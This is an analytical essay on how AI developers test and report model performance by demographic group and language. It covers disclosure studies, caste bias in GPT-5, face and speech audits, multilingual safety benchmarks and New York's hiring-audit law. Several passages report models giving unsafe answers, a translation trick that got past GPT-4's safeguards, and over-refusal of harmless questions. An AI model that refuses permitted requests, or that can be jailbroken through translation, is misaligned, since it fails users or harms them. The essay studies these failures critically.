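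Meta dropped another recommendation that was closer to disaggregated evaluation. BSR had found that the company did not record whom hate speech targeted, and had proposed tracking how common attacks were on each group, such as Jews, Muslims or gay people. Meta had agreed to study the idea, but in the final update it said that its resources and capacity were limited, and that changes across its policies took "precedence over granular assessments for specific protected characteristics".

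That statement comes closest of all these records to a company admitting that it gave up measurement by group for lack of resources. Meta published it, so it does not have the leaks' selection problem. But Meta did not blame a launch or a new market. Facebook had operated in Israel and the Palestinian territories for years, and three years had passed since BSR's report in which the company could have built the tracking system.

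The policy changes may have mattered more than the staff shortage. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers in the United States and reduce what he called censorship. A company that wants to remove fewer posts has less use for detailed figures on hate speech, however much time and money it has. Without those figures, Meta could not say in the next crisis whether antisemitic posts had increased, as was the case in May 2021.

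## What developers report by group and by language

Leaks on the scale of Facebook's are rare, so the main public evidence of how most AI developers test their models is what they publish at release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Anka Reuel and 34 colleagues, is the first large-scale study of what these publications contain about social impacts. It examined 186 release reports from 2018 to 2025, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts. About two-thirds of the reports contained no evaluation of bias, and a similar share contained no evaluation of performance disparity.

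### How the study scored each report

The researchers gave each report seven scores from 0 to 3, one for each kind of social impact. Besides bias and performance disparity, they looked for evaluations of sensitive content (such as hate speech), environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one without details, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to interpret. For example, a developer that claimed to have checked its model "in many languages" would score 1. It would score 2 if it published accuracy figures of 90% in English and 82% in Hindi, and 3 if it also explained where the questions came from and who translated them.

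The scores measure how much developers disclose about their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could earn a 3 for a thorough description of a test with 20 badly translated questions. The study also covered only general-purpose models, so a test of a finished product, such as the voice assistant in Brazil, would not count.

The researchers also scored 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Across all seven subjects, first-party results averaged 0.77 and third-party results 2.64. Part of this gap arises because a release report gets a zero for every subject it omits, while the researchers included outside papers only if they evaluated at least one of the subjects. The 0.77 also seems to include results that developers published later, since the study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average only 0.56.

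A fairer comparison leaves out reports with no evaluation of the subject. Judging from the quarterly figures, the 61 reports with any evaluation of bias averaged about 2.1, and the 65 with any evaluation of performance disparity averaged about 2.0. Outside evaluations of Google's models averaged 2.8 and 3.0 on the same subjects. Developers who publish results therefore explain them somewhat less fully than outsiders do, but the bigger problem is that most developers publish no results on these subjects.

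### Bias and performance disparity

In this study, bias mostly refers to what a model's output implies about people, such as making every nurse in a story a woman, and not to how well the model works for them. A model could write stereotyped stories and still answer women's and men's questions equally well, so a bias test can't replace a disaggregated evaluation of performance.

Developers differ in which of the two they report. These are average scores for some of the best-known:

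| Developer | Country | Models | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | US | 15 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | Canada | 6 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | US | 8 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | US | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | US | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | China | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | France | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | China | 10 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| xAI | US | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

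Mistral and Alibaba reported almost nothing on bias but did better than most on performance disparity. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, and EuroLLM, a European consortium, show the same pattern, scoring 2 and 3 on performance disparity and zero on bias. All four promote their models' ability in several languages, and they probably did better on performance disparity because the researchers counted scores by language as evidence about it.

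If so, entering new markets can encourage disaggregated evaluation by language. A company that wants customers in India has a commercial reason to publish a good score in Hindi. It has much less reason to publish separate scores for older and younger Hindi speakers, because few customers will choose a model on that basis and a gap between the scores could embarrass the company.

Bias reporting has declined, while reporting on performance disparity shows no clear trend. The averages below weight the study's quarterly figures by the number of reports and omit three reports from before 2021.

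| Year | Reports | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

New developers that never reported on bias could have caused some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. The 11 models from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09 on bias, the highest figure since early 2023, so the decline may have ended, but 11 models are too few to be sure.

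A crowded release schedule could explain part of the pattern. The two busiest quarters in the data had 22 models each, and their average bias scores, 0.23 and 0.32, were the lowest of any quarter from 2023 on, as we would expect if the rush to release displaced bias testing. However, the average scores for performance disparity in those quarters were 0.68 and 0.55, not far below the overall average of about 0.7. The number of models released in a quarter is also a poor measure of how many weeks each team had, and different developers released models in different quarters.

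### Why developers report so little

In September 2025, the researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, it was "something we downplay".

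Sensitive content gets more attention, and half of the release reports included an evaluation of it. An interviewee explained that corporate customers worry about their reputations and already treat toxic output as a business risk, but see less reputational risk in bias and performance disparity. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone can spread quickly, while a five-point gap in accuracy is visible only across many outputs. Some participants in the ten-team study by Madaio and colleagues reasoned the same way, ranking groups by how much publicity a failure might attract.

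One interviewee said that most categories had no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones was "incredibly time consuming". Someone at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff, and another interviewee noted that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation.

Most of these explanations concern what the company rewards, and a developer that tests only when testing helps sell the product might not test more with another month. None of them involves a launch date or a new market, though the complaint about time comes close. The interviews are limited evidence on new markets because the researchers had much less success recruiting people outside Europe and North America.

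The interviews also do not show whether developers skip these tests or run them and keep the results private. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report least where bad results could damage their reputations or attract regulators. A later deadline would not give a developer a reason to publish a bad result it is withholding, but something like a legal duty would.

### Who runs the tests in system cards

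Developers run most of the evaluations in system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched the evaluations cited in 75 system cards for leading models to the organizations that ran them and to their funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside organizations worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

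Disaggregated evaluation is more vulnerable to a deadline when developers rely on internal testing, because the people who would run it answer to the company that set the date. Outside testers might also bring local knowledge that headquarters lacks, but adding more of them would not necessarily produce more results by group. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that developers had arranged with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but left them out of the study because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

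### Languages hidden inside a collection

A developer that wants to show its model is safe in many languages usually relies on a multilingual dataset built by someone else. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what such datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French. They examined 20 datasets and treated each language within a dataset separately. For each language, they compared the dataset's published description with the methods section of its paper and, where possible, with the publicly downloadable files.

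Their clearest example is UbuntuGuard, a 2026 safety benchmark that covers ten African languages. It started with questions that experts had written in English. AI models turned these into policies and conversations, and software translated them. One native speaker of each language then checked 20 samples, and an automatic measure scored the translations, with 70 as the minimum acceptable.

The Swahili policies scored 93.30. The Hausa policies scored 66.37, below the creators' own minimum, but the creators released them anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was specific to the policies. If the policies in all nine other languages had scored as well as the Swahili ones, the average would have been 90.6, and a developer that cited it could not have told from it that the Hausa policies scored low.

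Every language went through the same steps, so a deadline that cut short the work on Hausa cannot explain the difference. A company that gives all 40 of its new locales an identical two-week check could see a similar difference. To avoid that, it would need to look at each locale's score separately and spend longer on those that fell short.

The human check was also too small to give much assurance. If one translation in ten were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty ones about 12% of the time. Testers could not use the benchmark to compare demographic groups either, because AI models wrote the conversations and there were no real speakers whose age or region could be recorded.

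Onuoha and colleagues found other ways in which a claim to have tested a language can mislead:

- None of the datasets had any Hausa material labelled as concerning self-harm, even in translation. A developer could test its model on all of them and learn nothing about how it responds to a suicidal Hausa speaker.
- TukaBench, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, should contain 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper, but its creators had released only 300.
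- Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so good results on two of them are not independent evidence.
- Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to a test in Swahili that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents. Someone who heard that a government body had tested safety in Swahili might wrongly assume that it had covered hate speech.

Only six of the 25 language portions of the datasets came with a measure of how well annotators in that language agreed about what was harmful. In one of them, Kenyan annotators who sorted passages by severity scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With labels that inconsistent, a model could score badly even if its judgements were reasonable.

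The gaps depended on more than the amount of data or money behind a language. Swahili had misinformation data from native speakers because researchers had responded to an election, while French had only translated data on that subject. Local researchers' interests evidently affect coverage too, as they do for the models that Occhini and colleagues counted.

Only one person judged each language portion in the audit, and the team did not measure how often two people would reach the same verdict, a failing it criticizes in others. The translation scores and file counts do not depend on such judgements. Onuoha and colleagues examined datasets, not system cards, so they could not show how many developers rely on the weak datasets. They recommend that any developer claiming to have tested "14 languages" state the size and origin of the test in each language and how it was checked.

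### Two model releases in September 2026

Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI show how this reporting compares with the markets that developers serve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. These are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the general-use version, usually replies in the user's language. Anthropic offers its models throughout the European Economic Area, which alone has 30 countries and more than 20 official languages.

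The card includes a warning that "output quality varies by language" and supports it with results from two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU. GMMLU is a multiple-choice exam, originally in English, that is available in 42 languages, while MILU draws on exams in Indian languages. The card also includes SWE-bench Multilingual, but the languages in that test are programming languages.

The card reports safety under separate headings for types of conversation and types of harm, such as suicide, eating disorders and election interference. It has no safety heading for language, so a reader who wants to know how safely the model responds in Hausa has to search sections on other subjects.

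The test most closely related to demographic groups is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. It describes a situation and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, it might mention a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them needed help. The right answer is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell. The benchmark covers stereotypes common among English speakers in the United States. It tests the model's assumptions about groups such as old people, so a model could pass it while giving old users worse answers than young ones.

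Anthropic devoted about two pages to multilingual performance, three to this bias test, and 27 to the possible welfare of the model. Page counts are a crude guide to effort, since the results of a test in 42 languages can fit into one table. But they suggest that the company had enough time and staff for long evaluations of subjects it considered important.

Anthropic also has something like a release gate for the most serious risks. Its policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and outside testers' findings on these risks contribute to its launch decisions.

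Anthropic has repeated these tests despite a fast schedule. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, 69 days after the date on the previous system card. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the new version's card section by section. The section numbers in his review match those in the September card, from biological threats (2.2) to prompt injection (5.2), the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model.

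Once a test is part of this routine, a company can run it again within weeks. The first disaggregated evaluation of older Hindi speakers would take much longer, because someone would have to recruit them, obtain their consent and collect their requests. Rapid release therefore favours tests that already exist. This claim is narrower than the one practitioners make about launch pressure, and it fits the public record better.

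OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within days of the system card for Fable 5.1. It published the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, in languages including Hindi, Filipino, Thai, Lithuanian and Latvian. In all five, OpenAI introduces Astra as the world's most intelligent model and cites its scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench as support. These benchmarks test advanced mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and hacking, and none of them measures how well Astra understands Thai or Latvian. The Filipino version lists the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%, while the other four list 99.9%.

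In its safety summary, OpenAI reports that Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those requests came from real use, which makes the test more realistic, but most of the test is probably in the languages people already use most. If 2% of the requests were in Filipino, a ten-point drop in Astra's safety score for Filipino would lower the overall score by only 0.2 points.

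The summary also includes the finding that Astra applies its special limits for users under 18 more consistently. Because this finding concerns only those limits, it doesn't show whether Astra answers teenagers' ordinary questions as well as it answers adults'.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. Six days later, the company added a caution to the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, passing a test in one language does not establish that a model will be reliable when it is sold in another.

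Anthropic or OpenAI may have compared Claude's or Astra's answers across many groups of users and kept the results private, as Facebook did with its error rates for Arabic dialects. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind the study of 186 release reports, therefore treats a missing result in its database of AI evaluations as "a claim not made".

A published score can be just as hard to interpret. Many of GMMLU's questions are translated from an exam that includes American history and law. A high score in Portuguese shows that a model can answer those questions in Portuguese. A farmer in the Northeast of Brazil is more likely to ask about a crop disease, in regional vocabulary and with spelling mistakes. The developer would have to collect such questions from farmers to find out how well the model answers them.

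## Outside tests of products already in use

Outsiders can collect test data of this kind and use it to test any product already on sale. Gender Shades (2018) tested systems that classify gender from photographs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gathered 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and ran them through systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese supplier. The systems misclassified between 6% and 12% of the pictures overall, but less than 1% of those of lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of those of darker-skinned women.

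### Companies that the audit named

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using the same photographs. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| System | In the first test? | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
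| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first test released new versions within seven months of it. Microsoft and Face++ were evidently able to remove most of the gap in under a year, so before the test they probably lacked a reason to look for it more than they lacked the means to fix it. Bad publicity gave them that reason, as some participants in the ten-team study would have expected.

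The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody measured their error rates in the first round, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The re-test also used photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru had already described in public, so a company could have tuned its system to similar faces and improved less for everyone else.

Two of these products have no current error rate because IBM stopped selling general-purpose face analysis in 2020 and Microsoft withdrew its gender classifier in 2022.

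### Speech recognition in the companies' home market

In the Stanford test of speech recognition, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) used about 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate across systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best for both groups, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. Switching from Apple's system to Microsoft's would have reduced errors for both groups, but the error rate for Black speakers would still have been nearly twice the rate for white speakers.

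The systems were useless more often than the averages suggest. They got at least half the words wrong in more than a fifth of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of the recordings of white speakers.

All five companies are American and were selling an English-language product in their own country, so expansion into a new market cannot explain why nobody had closed this gap, although a crowded release schedule at home might. A shortage of speakers to record cannot explain it either, since tens of millions of Black people live in the United States.

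Koenecke and colleagues tested the systems as they were in 2019. The companies have since replaced them, so the figures do not describe today's error rates. Newer efforts focus on places where companies are now launching voice products. OpenAI is building Hindi voices, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Two months before that report, the research centre AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that tests voice products and other AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

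### Caste bias in OpenAI's models

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, most closely associated with India. Brahmins are traditionally at the top, and Dalits have long suffered discrimination and violence. By late 2025 India was ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025).

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published Nilesh Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. The magazine had given GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 105 English sentences with a blank to fill with either "Brahmin" or "Dalit". GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer in 80 of them (76%), compared with about 52 expected by chance. For example, it chose "Brahmin" for a clever man and "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner.

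GPT-4o, an earlier model, refused to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never refused, which complicates any comparison between them. If a model refuses 42% of the time and picks the stereotype in 76% of the remaining cases, its overall score is 44%. If its makers trained it to stop refusing, its score would rise to 76% with no change in what it associates with each caste. The product would still have become worse for Dalit users.

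The sentences came from a dataset published two years earlier in *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023). Older GPT models chose the caste stereotype in 63% to 79% of the examples, so GPT-5's rate was within that range. The comparison is rough because some of the older models were not chatbots and had to be scored differently.

OpenAI's usual bias tests would not have revealed the problem. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests for American stereotypes and does not cover caste. Two similar benchmarks also use US social categories, according to *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for Indian conditions. A model could get a perfect score on all three and still fill in every blank with the caste stereotype. In the same month as the magazine's test, OpenAI called GPT-5 its least biased model, based on a test of political slant (Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its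 least biased model yet* (2025)).

*Inspect India Evals* includes BharatBBQ, a version of the benchmark with 13 Indian categories, including caste, region, tribal community and whether someone is from a city or a village. The caste questions have to distinguish five groups, each with its own stereotypes, so replacing the racial labels in the American test would not produce them.

Asking a chatbot to choose between "Brahmin" and "Dalit" is artificial, since users seldom do so. People more often reveal their caste indirectly, and chatbots may be less careful when they do. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by replacing the names of groups with hints, such as saying that a person wears a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. As in the original benchmark's question about the phone shop, the right answer was that nobody could tell. Open-weight models,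 which anyone can download, showed more than six times as much bias with hints as with explicit labels.

Caste had the worst results of the six dimensions tested, and gender had the best. Showing the models worked examples before each question reduced hidden bias by 79%, but caste bias was still four times that of any other dimension. One weakness of the ranking is that Vedula and colleagues checked their 16 candidate caste hints with only ten people in India, compared with 100 people for the other dimensions. They also dropped race because annotators did not agree on any of its hints, so the test cannot show whether caste bias is worse than racial bias.

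Everyday writing tasks produce other failures. For the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's audit *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), David Sathuluri asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to polish professional biographies of people who called themselves Dalit. Gemini turned a "Dalit doctor" into one who treated "marginalized communities". Claude kept the word "Dalit" in one biography and deleted it from another. Grok was more likely to keep it, but it alone gave a manual scavenger (someone who clears human waste by hand, which Indian law forbids) a surname tied to communities forced into that work. The audit gives examples without counts, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often, and it cannot be used to rank the three products.

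### What IndQA measures

A month after the magazine's test, OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. It covers ten subjects, such as food, history, law and religion, in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions directly in each language instead of translating them, and listed what a good answer should include or avoid. A model checks each answer against the list and adds up the points.

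This involves far more local work than translating an American exam, and it addresses one of the criticisms of multilingual benchmarks. It was probably not a response to the caste test. OpenAI tried the questions on its best models as the experts wrote them and discarded any that most of the models could answer. It used GPT-5 for only part of this filtering, after the model's public launch in August 2025, so the project was under way well before the magazine published its results.

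None of IndQA's ten subjects is caste or bias. Some questions on law or religion may touch on caste, and one of the experts is a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity. But a question about the history of caste tests knowledge, and a model could answer it correctly and still assume that a sewage cleaner is a Dalit. IndQA also has no information about users, so it cannot show, for example, whether ChatGPT serves rural women as well as urban men.

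It also covers only ten of India's 22 official languages, besides English and Hinglish, and leaves out Urdu and Assamese, among others. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages because each has different questions. A low score in Odia might mean only that the Odia experts wrote harder questions. With an average of 190 questions per language, small improvements over time would also be hard to detect.

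OpenAI evidently had the money and time to recruit 261 experts for an Indian test. The test measures cultural knowledge, and a rising score on it helps to sell the product, much as scores by language do for the developers that publish them at release. The decision to measure cultural knowledge looks more like a choice of priorities than an effect of the schedule.

### Safety gaps between languages

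Tests of whether chatbots are equally safe in every language produced conflicting results in 2026. Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the Korea AI Safety Institute repeated an earlier kind of multilingual test on 13 models in ten languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was within one percentage point.

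In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same 75 prompts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

His result is unlikely to be due to chance, but his calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are 75 prompts in five versions. A fairer check compares each language with English separately. Eight prompts drew an unsafe answer in Swahili and a safe one in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight unsafe answers being in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had five such prompts, it would be 1 in 32. The true rate of unsafe answers in English may be above zero, since a model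 that gave them 4% of the time would still answer all 75 prompts safely about once in 20 attempts.

The choice of models accounts for much of the disagreement. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on the same prompts in four languages. It compares English with the average of all four, which makes any gap look smaller because that average includes English. The last column below excludes English from the average.

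| Model | Safety score in English (1 is safest) | Average in the other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The two strongest models show no gap between English and other languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scores 16 points lower outside English. A company entering a new market has a reason to pick the cheaper model if it wants to serve poorer customers at low cost. The perfect scores offer only limited reassurance, because prompts that a model always handles safely in English may be too easy to expose a weakness in another language.

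*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that even frontier models (the most capable available) can have large gaps. The ten it tested failed on 34.5% of attempts in English, 38.7% in Indonesian and 57.0% in Arabic. The benchmark ties its cases to particular countries instead of translating a common set, so part of the difference may come from harder Arabic cases rather than the language itself. But people in Egypt or Saudi Arabia will also ask about their own country, and a gap on those questions would affect them whatever its cause.

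Translation can bias the result in either direction. Gaikwad used translation software, and if the software garbles a harmful request, the model may answer something harmless and appear safe. A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Gaikwad excluded 25 copyright prompts for that reason, after the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba.

Incompetence may also explain part of the opposite finding in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), that 22 model configurations were most vulnerable in English. Lee and colleagues likewise found that models gave less harmful content in Korean than in English. With simpler prompts, this difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

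Another small model labelled the answers in Gaikwad's experiment as safe or unsafe, and it may well be less accurate in Yoruba than in English. No Yoruba speaker checked the seven Yoruba answers it marked as unsafe. If it wrongly marked one in ten safe answers as unsafe in other languages and none in English, those errors alone could have produced the whole gap. Gaikwad acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate labelling errors from translation errors or from real differences in the tested model.

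Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem of scoring by looking inside the model. Small open models have a recognizable internal signal that separates harmful from harmless English requests. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of this signal appeared when the harmful request was in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected. It was less than 10% in every case except Swahili in a Llama model, where it was about 27%. Yet Swahili was joint worst of the five languages in Gaikwad's test of a Llama model of similar size, so the internal signal may not reliably predict how a product will answer.

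Safety scores can also hide worse service for some users. A model that treats Korean as a sign of risk will give fewer harmful answers in Korean, but it may also refuse harmless questions. Lee and colleagues therefore paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. They mention another test in which a model made for Korean users had the lowest rate of unsafe answers and the highest rate of refusals. A company that compared only the rates of unsafe answers across its locales would have ranked that model best.

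### Scarce data and cultural fit

Many researchers attribute such gaps to a shortage of data. On this view, a company with unlimited time would still have them, because there is too little Yoruba text to train a good model. A natural remedy is to train on more text in the local language, as several Indian developers have done.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian and six global models and found little cultural fit in the Indian ones. The study gave the models survey questions about values and mapped their answers alongside those of people in each country. With the questions in their original form, the average American was closer to the average Indian on this map than any of the six Indian models was.

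They also chose 94 opinion-survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. No model leaned clearly towards Indian opinion. Asked about military rule, 30% of Indians called it very good and 17% very bad. Sarvam-M, one of the Indian models, answered "very bad" 98% of the time. It would be strange for an assistant to recommend military rule to 30% of its users, so this kind of mismatch is weak evidence that a product serves Indians badly.

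Knowledge is a fairer test. On 46 questions about Indian customs, Sarvam-M got 79% right, while Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from, got 81%. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the models they were built from. Three did worse on these questions, one of them falling from 57% to 45%, and the fourth gained three points. All the models did better on American customs, but there were only 20 American questions, and they may have been easier.

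The researchers then asked 115 Indians to write short pieces, such as an essay about a favourite festival. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western, or described Indian life as if to a foreigner. A company that checked only Sarvam-M's Hindi before launching it in India would have missed these effects.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a lack of text that reflects Indian life, especially in the first and largest stage of training. That is plausible, since a model can learn Hindi grammar from translated American articles, but it is not the whole explanation. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write thousands of stories about events such as Indian weddings. Dominant castes and religions appeared far more often than their share of the population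 would predict, and probably more often than in the training data. If 70% of the wedding stories a model learns from are about dominant castes, and it always writes the most typical story, all of its own stories will be about them. Adding more varied stories to the training data might lower the 70% but still leave the model writing only about dominant castes.

A shortage of training data can account for a gap in performance, but it doesn't explain why the company had not measured the gap. Training a model to serve Yoruba speakers well may take billions of words, but a few hundred good questions are enough to show that a model serves them poorly. The Stanford researchers needed 20 hours of recordings, and the magazine needed 105 sentences.

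### Whether better models close the gaps

Another rival explanation is that local testing matters little because general progress will close the gaps anyway. The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 support this, as do the gaps of under one point that Lee and colleagues found. Gaikwad contrasts his 9.3% with a 2023 test of GPT-4, in which translating requests into low-resource languages led to unsafe answers 79% of the time. That drop overstates the progress, because the earlier test used a different model and counted a request as a failure if the answer was unsafe in any of several languages.

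*XL-SafetyBench* includes a more direct check. It gave ten models 500 exam questions in each of ten languages and compared their scores with their safety and their sensitivity to local culture. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, exam scores correlated strongly with cultural sensitivity (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) and moderately with safety. This was mostly because good models did well on everything and all the models did best in English. After removing the average for each model and each language, the correlation with cultural sensitivity fell to 0.23 and the correlation with safety almost disappeared.

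A model that is unusually good at exams in Hindi is not especially likely to be safe in Hindi. Korean had the lowest average exam score of the ten languages, at 84.4%, but the second-highest score for cultural sensitivity, at 59.8%. Turkish had nearly the same exam score but scored only 38.5% for sensitivity. Someone choosing where to test first could not have predicted this difference in sensitivity from the exam results.

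The results on caste are stronger evidence that general progress is not enough. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, yet it chose the caste stereotype about as often. General progress seems to reduce the failures that developers already measure, such as unsafe answers to well-known kinds of request, and caste bias was not among them. Even when a failure does become less common, a company can only find out by testing in each language. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examined bias tests after translation, warns that such tests easily mislead and that its own results do not show any model to be fair or unfair in a given language.

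### Why the caste bias reached users

OpenAI could have tested GPT-5 for this bias before launch. The test sentences had been public since 2023, and a model can complete 105 of them in minutes. India was also an established, major market, so ranking markets by commercial importance should have put it near the front. OpenAI may not have known about the dataset, may have run the test and considered the result tolerable, or may have found the problem too late to fix it without delaying the launch. The schedule would be to blame only in the last case, and outsiders cannot tell which of these explains why GPT-5 launched with the bias.

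A team close to launch may also prefer not to look for a bias like this one, because finding it takes minutes but reducing it without making the model worse at something else takes perhaps weeks. OpenAI's internal messages and test logs could show whether that happened, as Facebook's documents did for its missing Amharic classifier.

Raji and Buolamwini came closer to identifying a cause than the other outside testers because they could compare companies that had faced bad publicity with companies that had not. They could not make a similar comparison for deadlines. Outsiders know when a product went on sale, but they seldom know how many weeks its team had for testing or who decided how to use that time.

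## Laws that require testing by group, language or market

New York City and the European Union have passed laws that require some companies to test by group or report results by language. These laws can help show whether a legal duty changes what companies do, although neither legislature designed them as experiments.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law places no duties on the company that built the tool, which is usually a separate supplier.

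The auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. Suppose 400 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and the tool advances 160 white applicants (40%) and 36 Black applicants (36%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 36 ÷ 40 = 0.90. Under a US convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

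If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can be a poor guide to who gets the job. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants could report equal shares above the median and still interview almost nobody from one group.

Impact ratios also don't measure accuracy. If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 1, even if 30 of the men it advanced could do the job well and only 15 of the women could, because it picked the wrong women. The law requires results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it doesn't require comparing how many of the people advanced from each group could do the job well.

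### How employers responded

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13 (3%).

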